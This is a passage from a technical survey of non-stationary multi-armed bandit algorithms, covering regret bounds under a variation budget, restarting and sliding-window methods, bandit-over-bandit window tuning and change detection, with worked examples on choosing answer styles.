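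This problem has at most 36 breakpoints. With two styles the expected number is about 18, because each draw repeats the previous style half the time. If the learner knew the number, the EXP3.S bound for known S, which grows as √(SKT), would give the same rate up to logarithms, because √(SKT) is at most T√(K/L) when S is at most T/L. A fixed budget is harder than a fixed number of changes because the adversary can make more and smaller changes as the horizon grows. With V constant, the number of blocks grows as T^(1/3). Besbes and colleagues stress this difference from the √T results of Garivier and Moulines and of Auer and colleagues, which hold when the number of changes does not depend on T.

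### When the average loss stops falling

Dividing the rate by T gives an average regret per round of order (KV/T)^(1/3), which depends on the drift per round, V/T. If V stays fixed while T grows, the drift per round and the average regret both go to zero. If V grows in proportion to T, neither goes to zero, and no algorithm can avoid regret that is linear in T. For example, with two arms and a variation budget of 0.001 per round, the adversary's blocks are 126 rounds long whatever the horizon, and the learner incurs about as much regret in the millionth round as in the thousandth.

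Besbes and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier result for means that follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) credits Slivkins with a 2014 bound of δ^(1/3) T for means that move by at most δ per round. This is the same rate with V = δT, leaving out K. Because of the cube root, δ has to fall to an eighth of its value to halve the bound.

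Budgets can also grow more slowly than T. If V is proportional to T^β, with β between 0 and 1, the rate is T^((2+β)/3). This equals T^(2/3) for a constant budget (β = 0) and approaches T as β approaches 1.

### Jumps, smooth drift and noise

The adversary's means jump at the start of each block, but Jia, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, proved the same T^(2/3) lower bound with means that move continuously. In their construction, only the direction of drift changes abruptly. If the rate of drift must also change gradually, a policy that restarts at regular intervals has regret of order T^(3/5), up to logarithms. For a million rounds, that is about 4,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. Jia and colleagues conjecture that the achievable rate approaches √T as drift becomes smoother. They give seasonal demand and temperature as examples of smooth change.

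Much of the difficulty comes from noise in the ratings. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, adds a second budget, Q, which limits the sum over rounds of the largest reward variance of any arm. Up to one logarithmic factor, the minimax rate is then

K + √(KQ) + (KQVT)^(1/3) + √(KT) × min(V, √V)

or T if that is smaller. A style that users mark helpful half the time has a variance of 1/4, so 100,000 questions give Q = 25,000. With two styles and V = 1, the third term is about 1,710 and the fourth about 447. Without noise Q is zero, and apart from the K trials at the start, only the fourth term remains.

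The fourth term is the regret from checking arms that the learner is not otherwise playing. If ratings had no noise, a single trial would reveal an arm's mean, so the learner could try every arm once every H rounds and play the best one in between. The trials would add at most about KT/H to the regret, and drift between trials would add about HV. The two are equal at H = √(KT/V), for a total of order √(KVT). With noise, one trial reveals very little, and the learner has to repeat it hundreds of times while the mean keeps moving.

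Zhang's formula also covers budgets below 1/K, which the original theorem excludes. For ordinary noisy ratings, drift affects the rate only when V exceeds about √(K/T). In the example with two styles and 100,000 questions, this threshold is 0.0045, so total drift below about 0.45 percentage points does not affect the rate.

### Rexp3: restarting EXP3

To match the lower bound, Besbes and colleagues built an algorithm called Rexp3 from EXP3, which on its own never forgets. Rexp3 runs EXP3 for a batch of B rounds, resets all the weights to 1 and starts again. The settings are

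B = (K ln K)^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

ε = √( K ln K / ((e − 1) B) )

where ε is the share of the probability that EXP3 spreads evenly over all arms, with a maximum of 1. For two styles, 100,000 questions and V = 1, Rexp3 restarts every 2,403 questions and sets ε to 1.8 percent.

The proof splits the regret of each batch into two parts. The first is the loss from playing the best single arm of the batch instead of the best arm in each round. Let v be the part of the budget that falls within the batch. In any round, the best single arm trails the leading arm by at most 2v. If it trailed by more, the leading arm would stay ahead of it throughout the batch, since no mean moves by more than v, and would itself be the best single arm. The first part is therefore at most 2vB per batch, and at most 2BV summed over all batches.

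The second part is the regret of EXP3 against the best single arm, which is at most about 2.63√(BK ln K) per batch by the bound for static regret. There are about T/B batches, so the total regret is at most about

2.63 T √(K ln K / B) + 2BV

and the batch length above makes both terms of order (K ln K × V)^(1/3) T^(2/3). This argument requires no minimum gap between the arms. When two arms cross, they are hard to tell apart, but confusing them costs little. Garivier and Moulines count bad plays regardless of how much each one loses, which is why their bound becomes so large near a crossing. Nor does the argument depend on EXP3. Any algorithm whose static regret grows as √B could take its place.

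In the example, the upper bound on regret is about 11,000 of the 100,000 possible helpful answers, and the lower bound is about 250. Together, the two theorems determine how regret grows with V and T, but they leave a wide range for its actual size.

Restarting is crude, since Rexp3 discards its newest ratings along with the oldest. In the journal version, Besbes and colleagues therefore also analyse EXP3.S, which forgets continuously. They keep its α at 1/T but make ε depend on V:

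ε = ( 4VK ln(KT) / ((e − 1)² T) )^(1/3)

In the example this is about 7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent under Auer and colleagues' setting for an unchanging best arm. With the new setting, EXP3.S also achieves the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors.

### Growth rates in simulations

Besbes and colleagues tested Rexp3 in 2014 on two arms with rewards of 0 or 1. The reward probabilities followed opposite sine waves between 0 and 1, with a variation budget of V = 3. They averaged the regret over 20,000 runs for each of several horizons T between 3,000 and 40,000, then plotted log regret against log T and used the slope to estimate the exponent of T. In a second set of tests, the budget grew with the horizon as V = 3T^β.

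The 2019 version repeats the experiment with the retuned EXP3.S, mean rewards that oscillate more gently between 0.2 and 0.8, horizons of up to 300 million rounds, and only 100 runs each.

| β | Theory, (2+β)/3 | Rexp3, 2014 | EXP3.S, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.680 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.710 |
| 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.792 | 0.730 |
| 0.3 | 0.767 | 0.842 | 0.766 |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.769 |
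| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.921 | 0.812 |
| 0.6 | 0.867 | 0.952 | |
| 0.7 | 0.900 | 0.981 | |
| 0.8 | 0.933 | 0.994 | |
| 0.9 | 0.967 | 1.004 | |

The 2014 slopes exceed the theoretical exponent at every β, by 0.03 at β = 0 and by almost 0.09 at β = 0.5. Besbes and colleagues still took them as support for the theory. The slopes rise with β, as the theory predicts, but they are poor evidence for the exponent itself. They do not contradict the upper bound, since regret can grow faster than the bound for a while and still stay below it.

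Short horizons are a likely reason. At β = 0.5 the formula gives batches of 8 rounds for T = 3,000 and 19 rounds for T = 40,000. EXP3 can learn almost nothing in so few rounds, so Rexp3 plays nearly at random and its regret is nearly proportional to T. At β = 0.9 the budget 3T^0.9 is larger than T itself at every horizon tested, which is well outside the range the theorem covers.

The 2019 slopes are much closer to the theory, but the longer horizon may not be the only reason, because the algorithm changed too. Besbes and colleagues stopped at β = 0.5 because larger values would need horizons far beyond 300 million rounds to show the long-run growth rate. Few real systems will ever have that many rounds of feedback from one population. The slopes for β = 0.2 and above are slightly below the theoretical exponent, which is possible because the lower bound is for the worst-case path, not a sine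 wave. At β = 0 the wave is smooth enough for the T^(3/5) policy of Jia and colleagues.

In the same setting with β = 0.5, using V to retune ε lowered the slope for EXP3.S from 1, which means linear regret, to 0.812.

### The best window

A sliding window has the same two costs as a batch. First, its averages lag behind the current means. Every movement of the means affects the window for the next τ rounds, so over the whole horizon the lag costs about τV. Second, its averages are noisy. A window holds τ ratings for K arms, which gives errors of order √(K/τ) in each round and a cost of T√(K/τ) over the horizon. Without constants and logarithms, the regret is therefore about

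τV + T√(K/τ)

The first term grows with τ and the second shrinks. The derivative of the sum is V − (T√K / 2) τ^(−3/2), which is zero at

τ = (T√K / 2V)^(2/3) ≈ 0.63 K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

Making the two terms equal instead gives the same formula without the factor 0.63, and the sum is then only 6 percent above its minimum. This simpler value is the one that Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, use:

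τ = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

γ = 1 − K^(−1/3) (T/V)^(−2/3)

The discount factor has the same memory length, 1/(1−γ), as the window. It is also the block length L of the adversary, so the learner remembers for about as long as the worst-case problem stays still. The table applies the formulas to two styles:

| Horizon T | Budget V | Window τ | Discount factor γ | (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
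| 100,000 | 1 | 2,715 | 0.99963 | 2,714 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 679 | 0.99853 | 5,429 |
| 800,000 | 8 | 2,715 | 0.99963 | 21,715 |

If the drift is eight times as large over the same horizon, the window is a quarter as long and the regret rate doubles. In the last row, V and T are both eight times as large as in the first, but the window is the same because it depends only on the drift per round. If the drift in the first row is steady, the means move by 0.027 within one window, and √(K/τ) is also 0.027. The formula sets the window to the length at which drift and noise cause errors of about the same size.

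The way these lengths scale is more reliable than their exact values. Wei and Srivastava's proof for the restarting version of their method gives a bound of 3τV + 49T√(K/τ), ignoring rounding. Minimising this bound gives a window of about 11,000 rounds for the first row of the table, whereas minimising the simplified bound gives 1,710. All three lengths are proportional to (T/V)^(2/3) and differ only in constants that nobody claims are tight. For two arms and V = 1, the bound with the constant of 49 exceeds T until the horizon reaches about 280,000 rounds.

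### Restarts, windows and discounting under the same budget

Wei and Srivastava wanted to achieve the minimax rate with UCB methods, which do not require bounded rewards as EXP3 does. They started from MOSS, a variant of UCB1 that Audibert and Bubeck published in 2009. For fixed means, its worst-case regret is at most 49√(KT), without the factor of √(log T) in the corresponding bound for UCB1. Resetting MOSS restarts it every τ rounds. Sliding-window MOSS keeps the last τ rounds and plays the arm with the highest value of

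(average reward of arm i in the window) + √( η max(ln(τ / (K nᵢ)), 0) / nᵢ )

where nᵢ is the number of plays of arm i in the window and η is a constant above 1/2. The allowance reaches zero once an arm has had its equal share of the window, τ/K plays. With two arms, τ = 2,715 and η = 1, an arm with 100 recent plays has an allowance of 0.16, while a favourite with 1,358 or more has none. In sliding-window UCB even the favourite would still have an allowance of about 0.06 at ξ = 0.6.

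The restarting and sliding-window versions of MOSS both have regret of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), with no logarithmic factors. Wei and Srivastava consider restarts inefficient because regret builds up quickly just after the learner erases its past observations. However, the drift term in the proof is larger for the sliding window, 5τV instead of 3τV, because a window usually overlaps two blocks of τ rounds and drift from both can bias its averages.

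For discounting, Wei and Srivastava kept the discounted UCB of Garivier and Moulines, but replaced ln n in the allowance with ln τ and set γ as above. Their bound is of order ln T × (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The extra ln T, which is 11.5 for 100,000 rounds, arises because old ratings keep some weight, which also causes the longer write-off after a breakpoint. In the example with V = 1 and ξ = 0.6, that weight is small enough for the proof only after about 17,000 rounds, more than six times the memory length, and the drift over the whole period is counted as possible bias. The drift term becomes 17τV. The number of memory lengths in this period grows as ln T, so the bound grows by the same factor relative to the minimax rate. This is only an upper bound, and Wei and Srivastava do not show that discounted UCB suffers the extra factor on any problem.

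In return, discounting saves a lot of storage. Discounted UCB keeps four numbers for two arms at any horizon. Sliding-window MOSS keeps 2,715 choices and their rewards in the example, and about 271,000 for a horizon of 100 million with the same V. The saving disappears if rewards have occasional extreme values, because the learner then uses a robust average, which cuts off rewards above a limit that depends on how much data the arm has. Under discounting that amount rises and falls, so the learner has to keep every original reward in case the limit changes.

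Wei and Srivastava compared the methods over 500 runs on two problems with three arms and rewards of 0 or 1. The reward probabilities followed a Brownian motion with V = 8.09 in one problem and sine waves with V = 3 in the other. Discounted UCB and both versions of MOSS had less regret than Rexp3 and EXP3.S, and the MOSS versions had the least of these. Discounted UCB did much better here than in Chen's comparison, where its regret grew in proportion to T. Discounted Thompson sampling, which picks arms by drawing from a probability distribution over their means, beat all of them while the best arm stayed the same, but it incurred more regret each time the best arm changed and finished with more than both versions of MOSS. All of Wei and Srivastava's methods require V/T as an input, which a learner cannot observe in practice.

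## Choosing the memory length when the drift is unknown, 2018 to 2026

A learner that doesn't know V has to guess it when setting its window. The simplified bound τV + T√(K/τ) shows roughly how much a wrong guess increases regret.

### The cost of a wrong window

At the best window, the noise term T√(K/τ) is exactly twice the lag term τV. A window c times as long multiplies the lag term by c and divides the noise term by √c, so it multiplies the whole bound by

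(c + 2/√c) / 3

For two answer styles, 100,000 questions and V = 1, the best window by this bound is 1,710 rounds. The last column of the table gives the value of V for which each window is best.

| Window | Relative to the best | Bound, relative to its minimum | V that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 1/10 | 2.14 | 32 |
| 428 | 1/4 | 1.42 | 8 |
| 855 | 1/2 | 1.11 | 2.8 |
| 1,710 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
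| 3,420 | 2 | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| 6,840 | 4 | 1.67 | 0.125 |
| 17,100 | 10 | 3.54 | 0.03 |

Because the best window changes only as V^(−2/3), moderate errors in estimating V have a limited effect on the regret bound. Overestimating V by a factor of 8 raises the bound by 42 percent, and underestimating it by the same factor raises it by 67 percent. The difference is greater for large errors. A window 100 times too short multiplies the bound by 6.7, and one 100 times too long multiplies it by 33. A learner with no information about V should therefore lean towards forgetting too fast.

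This calculation uses an upper bound, and actual regret can behave differently. For example, V can be large even if the best arm never changes, in which case a very long window may work best. Simulations do not resolve the question either, because they often give the learner information it would not have in practice. Chen found that both kinds of forgetting were very sensitive to their settings. Chen also noted that the window formula gave sliding-window UCB an "oracle-like" advantage, because it used the number of changes, which is rarely known in advance in real applications.

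### Ignoring V

The simplest way to choose a window without V is to leave V out of the formula:

τ = K^(1/3) T^(2/3)

This is the window for V = 1. The lag term is then V K^(1/3) T^(2/3) and the noise term K^(1/3) T^(2/3), so regret is of order K^(1/3) (V + 1) T^(2/3). Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, derived a bound of this kind for linear bandits, in which the mean reward of each option is a weighted sum of its features. In the extended version, *Hedging the Drift*, Cheung and colleagues gave the corresponding result for K separate arms. (The linear analysis turned out to contain an error, and *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) quotes V^(1/4) T^(3/4) for windows in linear bandits even when V is known. The result for separate arms still stands.)

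If V stays constant as T grows, the regret bound for this untuned window has the best possible exponent of T. But the bound grows in proportion to V, whereas the tuned bound grows only as V^(1/3). Once V reaches T^(1/3), the untuned bound is of order T, which is uninformative because regret can never exceed T.

For 100,000 questions, a total drift of T^(1/3) is about 46, or less than 0.05 percentage points per question. At this pace, the means can move by a total of 1.26 within the untuned window of 2,715 rounds, which is more than the full range from 0 to 1. The window's averages may then be almost unrelated to the current means. The tuned window would be 210 rounds, and the tuned rate is about 9,800, a tenth of the horizon.

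### Letting a second bandit choose the window

Cheung and colleagues wanted a method whose regret stays sublinear for any V that grows more slowly than T. They considered estimating V first, but past drift is no guide to future drift if the means can follow any path. Instead, they let a second bandit algorithm choose the window and judge each window by the reward it earns. They call the method bandit-over-bandit. It works as follows:

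1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of H rounds.
2. Draw up a list of candidate windows from 1 to H, each longer than the last by a constant factor.
3. At the start of each block, let EXP3 draw one window from the list.
4. Run sliding-window UCB from scratch for the whole block with that window.
5. Add up the block's rewards, rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1, and let EXP3 raise the weight of the window that earned it.

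For EXP3, each window is an arm and each block is a round. In Cheung and colleagues' first version, H is d^(2/3) √T, where d is the number of features. Two separate arms are the case d = 2, so for 100,000 questions a block has 501 rounds. There are eight candidates:

1, 2, 5, 14, 34, 84, 206, 501

Spacing the candidate windows by a constant factor, here about 2.4, keeps the list short. If the best window lies between two candidates, the one nearer in ratio is off by a factor of at most about 1.6. By the formula above, this adds only 5 percent to the bound, except for the shortest windows, where rounding matters.

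The larger problem is that the list stops at 501. For V = 1, Cheung and colleagues' formula gives a tuned window of about 3,420 rounds, almost seven times the longest candidate. The simplified bound for separate arms is about a third higher at a window of 501 than at 1,710, where it is lowest.

EXP3 also has only 200 blocks to learn from, and Cheung and colleagues' settings make it spread 22 percent of its probability evenly over the eight candidates. On average, each candidate gets five or six blocks from this exploration alone, including the window of 1, with which a learner alternates between the two styles. The bound on EXP3's loss is 2.63√(200 × 8 × ln 8), or about 150 blocks' worth of reward out of 200. The bound therefore guarantees very little at this horizon, although the real loss should be far smaller because most windows earn similar amounts.

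### Why the learner has to start again in each block

The learner discards all its ratings every 501 rounds so that EXP3's guarantee applies. That guarantee requires that the reward for a choice not depend on earlier choices. With a restart, the reward of a block depends only on the window chosen for it, the means during the block and chance. Cheung and colleagues explain that the proof would fail if EXP3 instead picked a new window in every round and applied it to whatever ratings the learner had. If EXP3 picked a window of 200, for example, the ratings in those 200 rounds would depend on the arms the learner had played, and those would depend on the windows EXP3 had picked before. A learner that had used 200 all along might have different ratings and play a different arm, so EXP3 would be comparing windows on data that no fixed window would have produced.

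### Where the extra regret comes from

Bandit-over-bandit adds a third term to the bound. EXP3 plays T/H rounds, each of them a block, so it loses about √(T/H) blocks against the best candidate. A block is worth at most H, which makes the loss H√(T/H) = √(HT). Without logarithms, total regret is therefore about

τV + T√(K/τ) + √(HT), with τ no longer than H

where τ is the best window on the list. Short blocks keep the third term small, but they also rule out long windows and so make the second term large. With τ = H and a fixed number of arms, the second and third terms are about T/√H and √(HT). They are equal at H = √T, where both are T^(3/4).

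If V is at least 1, the window √(T/V) fits into a block of √T rounds. With this window, the lag term is √(TV) and the noise term, ignoring K, is V^(1/4) T^(3/4). The noise term is larger because V is less than T, and it is at least as large as the T^(3/4) that EXP3 adds. The regret is therefore of order V^(1/4) T^(3/4), the rate in the 2019 conference paper.

Part of this loss came only from the analysis. The best window is of order (T/V)^(2/3), not √(T/V), and it fits into a block of √T rounds once V reaches T^(1/4). In the extended version, Cheung and colleagues treat the two cases separately and get

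(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + K^(1/4) T^(3/4)

for K separate arms, with blocks of √(KT) rounds. For two styles and 100,000 questions, bandit-over-bandit matches the rate for known V once V is above about 15. Below that the second term dominates. The gap is widest when V is constant, where it grows as T^(1/12), a factor of 2.6 at this horizon.

The table gives the exponent of T for two amounts of drift. It includes two earlier change-point detection methods that Cheung and colleagues list, one by Karnin and Anava (2016) for two arms and one by Luo and colleagues (2018).

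| Method | V constant | V = T^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Window tuned to a known V | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Window that ignores V | 0.67 | 1 |
| Karnin and Anava | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Bandit-over-bandit, first analysis | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Bandit-over-bandit, refined analysis | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The untuned window is better if the drift is known to be small, and bandit-over-bandit is better if the drift may be large. Choosing between them on this basis requires some knowledge of V.

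### Tests with unknown drift

In their first simulation, Cheung and colleagues used two arms whose means followed opposite sine waves between 0.2 and 0.8, with horizons from 30,000 to 240,000 rounds. With 2.5 cycles over the horizon and V known, sliding-window UCB with a tuned window had about 20 percent of the regret of EXP3.S as retuned by Besbes and colleagues. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a yes-or-no rating with even odds. Sliding-window UCB takes the noise level as an input and can shrink its allowances when the noise is low, which EXP3.S cannot do, so its advantage might be smaller with ordinary ratings.

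The second simulation compared bandit-over-bandit with the untuned window. The number of cycles now grew as T^(1/3), from 78 at the shortest horizon to 155 at the longest. Bandit-over-bandit had much less regret. The comparison put the untuned window at a disadvantage, though, because the theorem's length for it, (2T)^(2/3), covers almost exactly four cycles at every horizon, and both arms average 0.5 over four cycles. By contrast, at 240,000 rounds the tuned formula gives a window of about 390, and bandit-over-bandit's candidates include one of 300.

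The extended version by Cheung and colleagues adds a test with 100,000 rounds in which the mean rewards of two arms moved in straight lines between 32 randomly drawn pairs of values. Over 50 runs, bandit-over-bandit collected about as much reward as EXP3.S, although only EXP3.S knew V. The tuned window did best. Rewards could be negative, and ordinary UCB ended with a negative total.

They also used records of car loan applications to a large online lender in the United States. They took the first 50,000 applications, which cover 276 days, and fitted a linear model of how customers responded to prices, with separate weights for each day. The algorithms then set prices for simulated customers who followed the fitted models. Bandit-over-bandit had at least 24 percent less regret than the untuned window and ordinary UCB, and at least 32 percent less than the lender's own decisions. The measured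 V was about 190, but some of this may be noise from fitting each day separately, in which case the test exaggerates how fast customers changed.

In all of these tests of bandit-over-bandit, V is well above T^(1/4), where the algorithm's rate is optimal. For the random straight lines, V should be about 39, while T^(1/4) is 18. Cheung and colleagues did not report how the algorithm performs when drift is slow and the best window is longer than a block. Its bound is weakest in that case, which is probably the more common one for tastes that shift over months.

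### A limit that applies to every window

Bandit-over-bandit can at best do about as well as the best window on its list. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor ask how good that is when there is at most one breakpoint. The paper first appeared in November 2025 and they have since revised it. They prove that for sliding-window UCB with ξ = 2, and for every window from K to T, worst-case dynamic regret is at least

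(1/20) × min{ T, (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3) }

EXP3.S has regret of order at most √(KT log(KT)) on the same problems, so sliding-window UCB has the worse exponent even with the best window chosen in advance.

The proof uses two noise-free problems, one hard for short windows and one hard for long ones. To illustrate both, suppose there are two arms, a million rounds and a window of 7,434, the length Garivier and Moulines's formula gives for one change.

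In the first problem, one arm always gives a reward of 0.073 and the other always gives 0, but sliding-window UCB sets its allowances as if the ratings were noisy. If less than 15 percent of the plays in the window went to the worse arm, its allowance exceeds that of the better arm by more than 0.073 and the learner plays it again. Old plays keep dropping out of the window, so the learner must keep playing the worse arm to hold its share near 15 percent. By Mendelson and Tadmor's count, it plays the worse arm in at least 13 percent of all rounds after the window first fills up, or about 129,000 times, and loses at least 9,500. UCB with its full history would need about 4,500 such plays and would lose about 330.

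The gap of 0.073 is chosen to make the regret large. With a much larger gap, the learner would need far fewer trials of the worse arm, and with a much smaller one, each trial would add almost no regret. The regret is largest when the gap is of order √(K ln τ/τ), which gives regret of order T√(K ln τ/τ). This regret falls as the window gets longer.

Long windows do badly on the second problem. Both arms give a reward of 0 for the first 50 rounds, so the learner alternates and plays each of them 25 times. From round 51 onwards, one arm gives 1 and the other gives 0.84. The two indices are equal at the start of round 51, and the adversary, who knows the algorithm, assigns the reward of 1 to the arm that the learner is less likely to pick. The learner therefore picks the 0.84 arm with probability at least one half. If it does, that arm's index rises to 0.58, against 0.56 for the other, so the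 learner picks it again. Each further play raises its average by more than its allowance shrinks, so the learner keeps picking it, while the better arm's record still contains only its 25 zeros.

Mendelson and Tadmor call this belief inertia, meaning that evidence from before the change keeps the learner from revising its ranking. The learner keeps its old ranking until the old zeros start to leave the window, about 7,400 rounds later, and incurs regret of 0.16 per round until then. In general, belief inertia causes regret of at least τ/42. UCB with its full history never drops the zeros, so it can keep the old ranking until the end. For two arms and a million rounds, Mendelson and Tadmor prove that a single breakpoint can cause UCB regret of at least 458,000.

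The adversary can use whichever problem is worse for the chosen window, so the learner does best with a window that makes them about equally bad. Its length τ is of order T^(2/3), up to factors involving the number of arms and a logarithm, and the regret is then of the same order.

### How much this limit matters

At T = 1,000,000 with two arms, the general formula gives a lower bound of about 1,500, or 0.15 percent of the horizon. The more detailed inequalities in the proof raise this to about 3,800, with the best window at about 51,000 rounds. This still doesn't show that EXP3.S is better at this horizon, because √(KT ln(KT)) is about 5,400 before any constant is applied. Even if that constant is 1, which is generous to EXP3.S, the general lower bound exceeds the EXP3.S bound only after about three billion rounds. In the simulations of Garivier and Moulines and of Cheung and colleagues,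 sliding-window UCB clearly outperformed EXP3.S.

It also doesn't contradict the √(T log T) rate of Garivier and Moulines, which assumes a fixed gap Δ. In their bound, the loss from relearning is of order T log τ / (Δτ), where τ is the window length. Mendelson and Tadmor let the adversary choose Δ after seeing the window. If Δ is of order √(ln τ/τ), this loss becomes T√(ln τ/τ), which is about T^(3/4) for Garivier and Moulines's window. The weaker a user's preference between two answer styles, the closer the problem is to Mendelson and Tadmor's case.

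A single breakpoint uses at most 1 unit of the variation budget V, so a window tuned to V = 1 has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, on all these problems. The new lower bound shows that no window length can improve on this rate across all of them. Windows are therefore nearly optimal when V measures the change, but not when S does. The theorem covers only sliding-window UCB with at most one breakpoint, and the paper does not prove whether discounted UCB has the same limit.

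### Trying several memory lengths on the same data

Bandit-over-bandit is slow because it tries one window at a time. If the learner could see how every option would have done, it could run all the candidate windows side by side. Yang, Yang and Zhang (2025) study that easier setting in *Discounted Online Convex Optimization*. The learner picks a point, such as a set of model weights, and then sees the whole loss function for the round. Their method runs one copy of gradient descent for each of the memory lengths T, T/2, T/4 and so on, down to a minimum. For T = 100,000 rounds and a minimum of about 100, that is 11 copies.

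These copies are hard to combine because the usual methods require all learners to have the same objective, while a copy with a memory of 1,000 rounds is designed to do well on roughly the last 1,000 rounds and another on the last 50,000. Yang and colleagues merge the copies one after another with a rule that can average two learners with different discount factors. Their regret bound holds for every discount factor in the range at once and is only a factor of √(log T) larger than the bound for a discount factor known in advance. This regret is measured against the best fixed point, with recent rounds weighted more heavily, so it isn't dynamic regret. Still, with full feedback, not knowing the right memory length raises the bound by only a logarithmic factor, whereas in bandit-over-bandit it can raise the bound by a power of T.

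A bandit can recover some of this advantage by setting aside some plays as probes, which collect data that all the candidates can share. *Adapting to Decision-Relevant Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Heterogeneous Bandits* (2026) feeds the probe results to a series of sliding windows, each twice as long as the one before. When drift is periodic, a passing phase can look like a lasting change in a window that is too short. The method therefore relies on a short window only if its results have agreed with those of the longest safe window. Its delay in finding a new best arm is at most about twice that of a learner given the period.

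Another approach works for linear bandits without constraints, where a choice can be any vector of any length. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) combines the outputs of several bandit algorithms with different settings and achieves regret of the optimal order √(d(1 + S)T), up to logarithms, without knowing S. Earlier ensembles had reached the √S dependence only when they knew S. The result does not cover bandits with K separate arms, because a learner cannot add or scale those choices.

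Bandit-over-bandit remains in use for harder problems, where it often adds more regret. In *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025), the learner chooses a point and sees only the loss at that point. Once per block, EXP3 selects a memory setting from the powers of 2. This again adds a term of order √(HT) to the regret, where H is the block length. The term is of order T^(5/6) for blocks of order T^(2/3), and T^(3/4) for blocks of order √T, which suffice when the losses are more strongly curved. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, using EXP3 to pick step sizes and restart times together from a geometric list.

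The spacing of the candidate list matters. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) studies arms whose states change even when they are not played, and uses EXP3 to choose V itself from evenly spaced values up to the maximum of 2T. With ten values, the smallest is 0.2T, which corresponds to a tenth of the greatest possible change in every round. Almost any real drift would be slower. A geometric list of the same length would cover slow drift as well.

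Practitioners can also tune the memory in advance on similar problems. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) uses discounted UCB to choose settings for the software that moves data between graphics processors. The algorithm's own parameters were tuned on clusters of 4 and 8 machines, then evaluated mainly on clusters of 16 and 32. Adaptation was tested with artificial changes, such as suddenly swapping the best option halfway through a 100-step run. Advance tuning works to the extent that real changes resemble the tested ones.

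### The price of not knowing

Some of the extra regret from not knowing V is unavoidable, at least when rewards have no noise. Zhang analyses a family of problems in which one arm may improve once, at an unknown time, while the arm the learner is playing stays the same. As in Garivier and Moulines's lower bound, a learner that checks other arms less can miss a change for longer. With two arms and a gap of g between them before and after the improvement, a learner that is willing to lose r in total if nothing changes can lose about g²T/r if the change comes. Zhang also gives a policy that achieves this trade-off up to a constant factor.

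With g = 0.5 and a million rounds, a learner that loses 500 in the stable case loses on the order of 500 if the change comes. Reducing the stable-case loss to 50 raises the loss under the change to the order of 5,000.

A learner that knew V would not face this choice. If V were 0, it could try each arm once and stop exploring, for a loss of about K. If V were 1, it could keep its loss to about √(KT). Suppose a learner that doesn't know V loses mK in the stable case, which is m times as much as necessary. Its loss after a change is then of order T/m, or √(T/K)/m times as much as necessary. The two factors are equal at m = (T/K)^(1/4), so on at least one of the two problems the learner loses at least about (T/K)^(1/4) times as much as one that knows V. For two arms and a million rounds, that is about 27 times as much.

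With noisy ratings, this penalty disappears from the worst-case rates. Even a learner that knows that nothing will change can then lose about √(KT), so regular checks need not add much to the worst-case loss. Algorithms that test for changes and restart can match the rate for known V up to logarithmic factors. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) continues this line of work. Zhang leaves open how often a learner that doesn't know V should check when the noise is low but non-zero.

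## Detecting changes and restarting, 2019 to 2026

A learner with a fixed window, discount factor or restart interval forgets at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. It could instead keep every rating until the data show a change, then discard them all and restart. Restarting at each of the S breakpoints would turn the task into S + 1 problems with fixed rewards. If these are equally long, an algorithm with regret of order √(Kn) over n rounds loses about √(KT/(S+1)) on each, or √(K(S+1)T) in total. For two answer styles, 100,000 questions and four changes of taste, this total is about 1,000. Sliding-window UCB cannot guarantee this rate even for a single change, whatever its window. But a learner that restarts has to find the breakpoints itself, and looking for them reduces its reward.

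### Checking arms that look bad

The lower bound of Garivier and Moulines shows that a learner has to keep trying arms it believes are inferior, or it can miss an improvement in one of them. The simplest plan is to use a fixed share α of all rounds for such trials, spread evenly over the K arms, which adds at most αT to the regret. Suppose an abandoned arm is now better than the favourite by ε. Telling this lead from chance takes about 1/ε² ratings of the arm, which take K/(αε²) rounds to collect. The learner loses ε in each of those rounds, so it loses K/(αε) before it detects the change, or εT if the horizon ends first. The loss is largest when these two amounts are equal, at √(KT/α). Balancing that against αT gives α = (K/T)^(1/3) and regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the example this is about 2,700, compared with 447 for √(KT).

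A learner can do better by matching the length and frequency of its checks to the size of the change it is looking for. Frequent short checks are enough to catch a large improvement, which shows up in a few trials. A small improvement takes many trials to confirm, but the learner loses little reward while it goes unnoticed, so long checks can be rare.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), in *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm*, used this idea in AdSwitch, the first algorithm to reach nearly √(KST) without knowing S. It works as follows:

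1. Put all arms in a "good" set and play them in turn.
2. Move an arm to the "bad" set once its ratings show, with high probability, that it is not the best.
3. From time to time, bring a bad arm back for a check.
4. If the ratings show a change, discard them all, return every arm to the good set and begin again.

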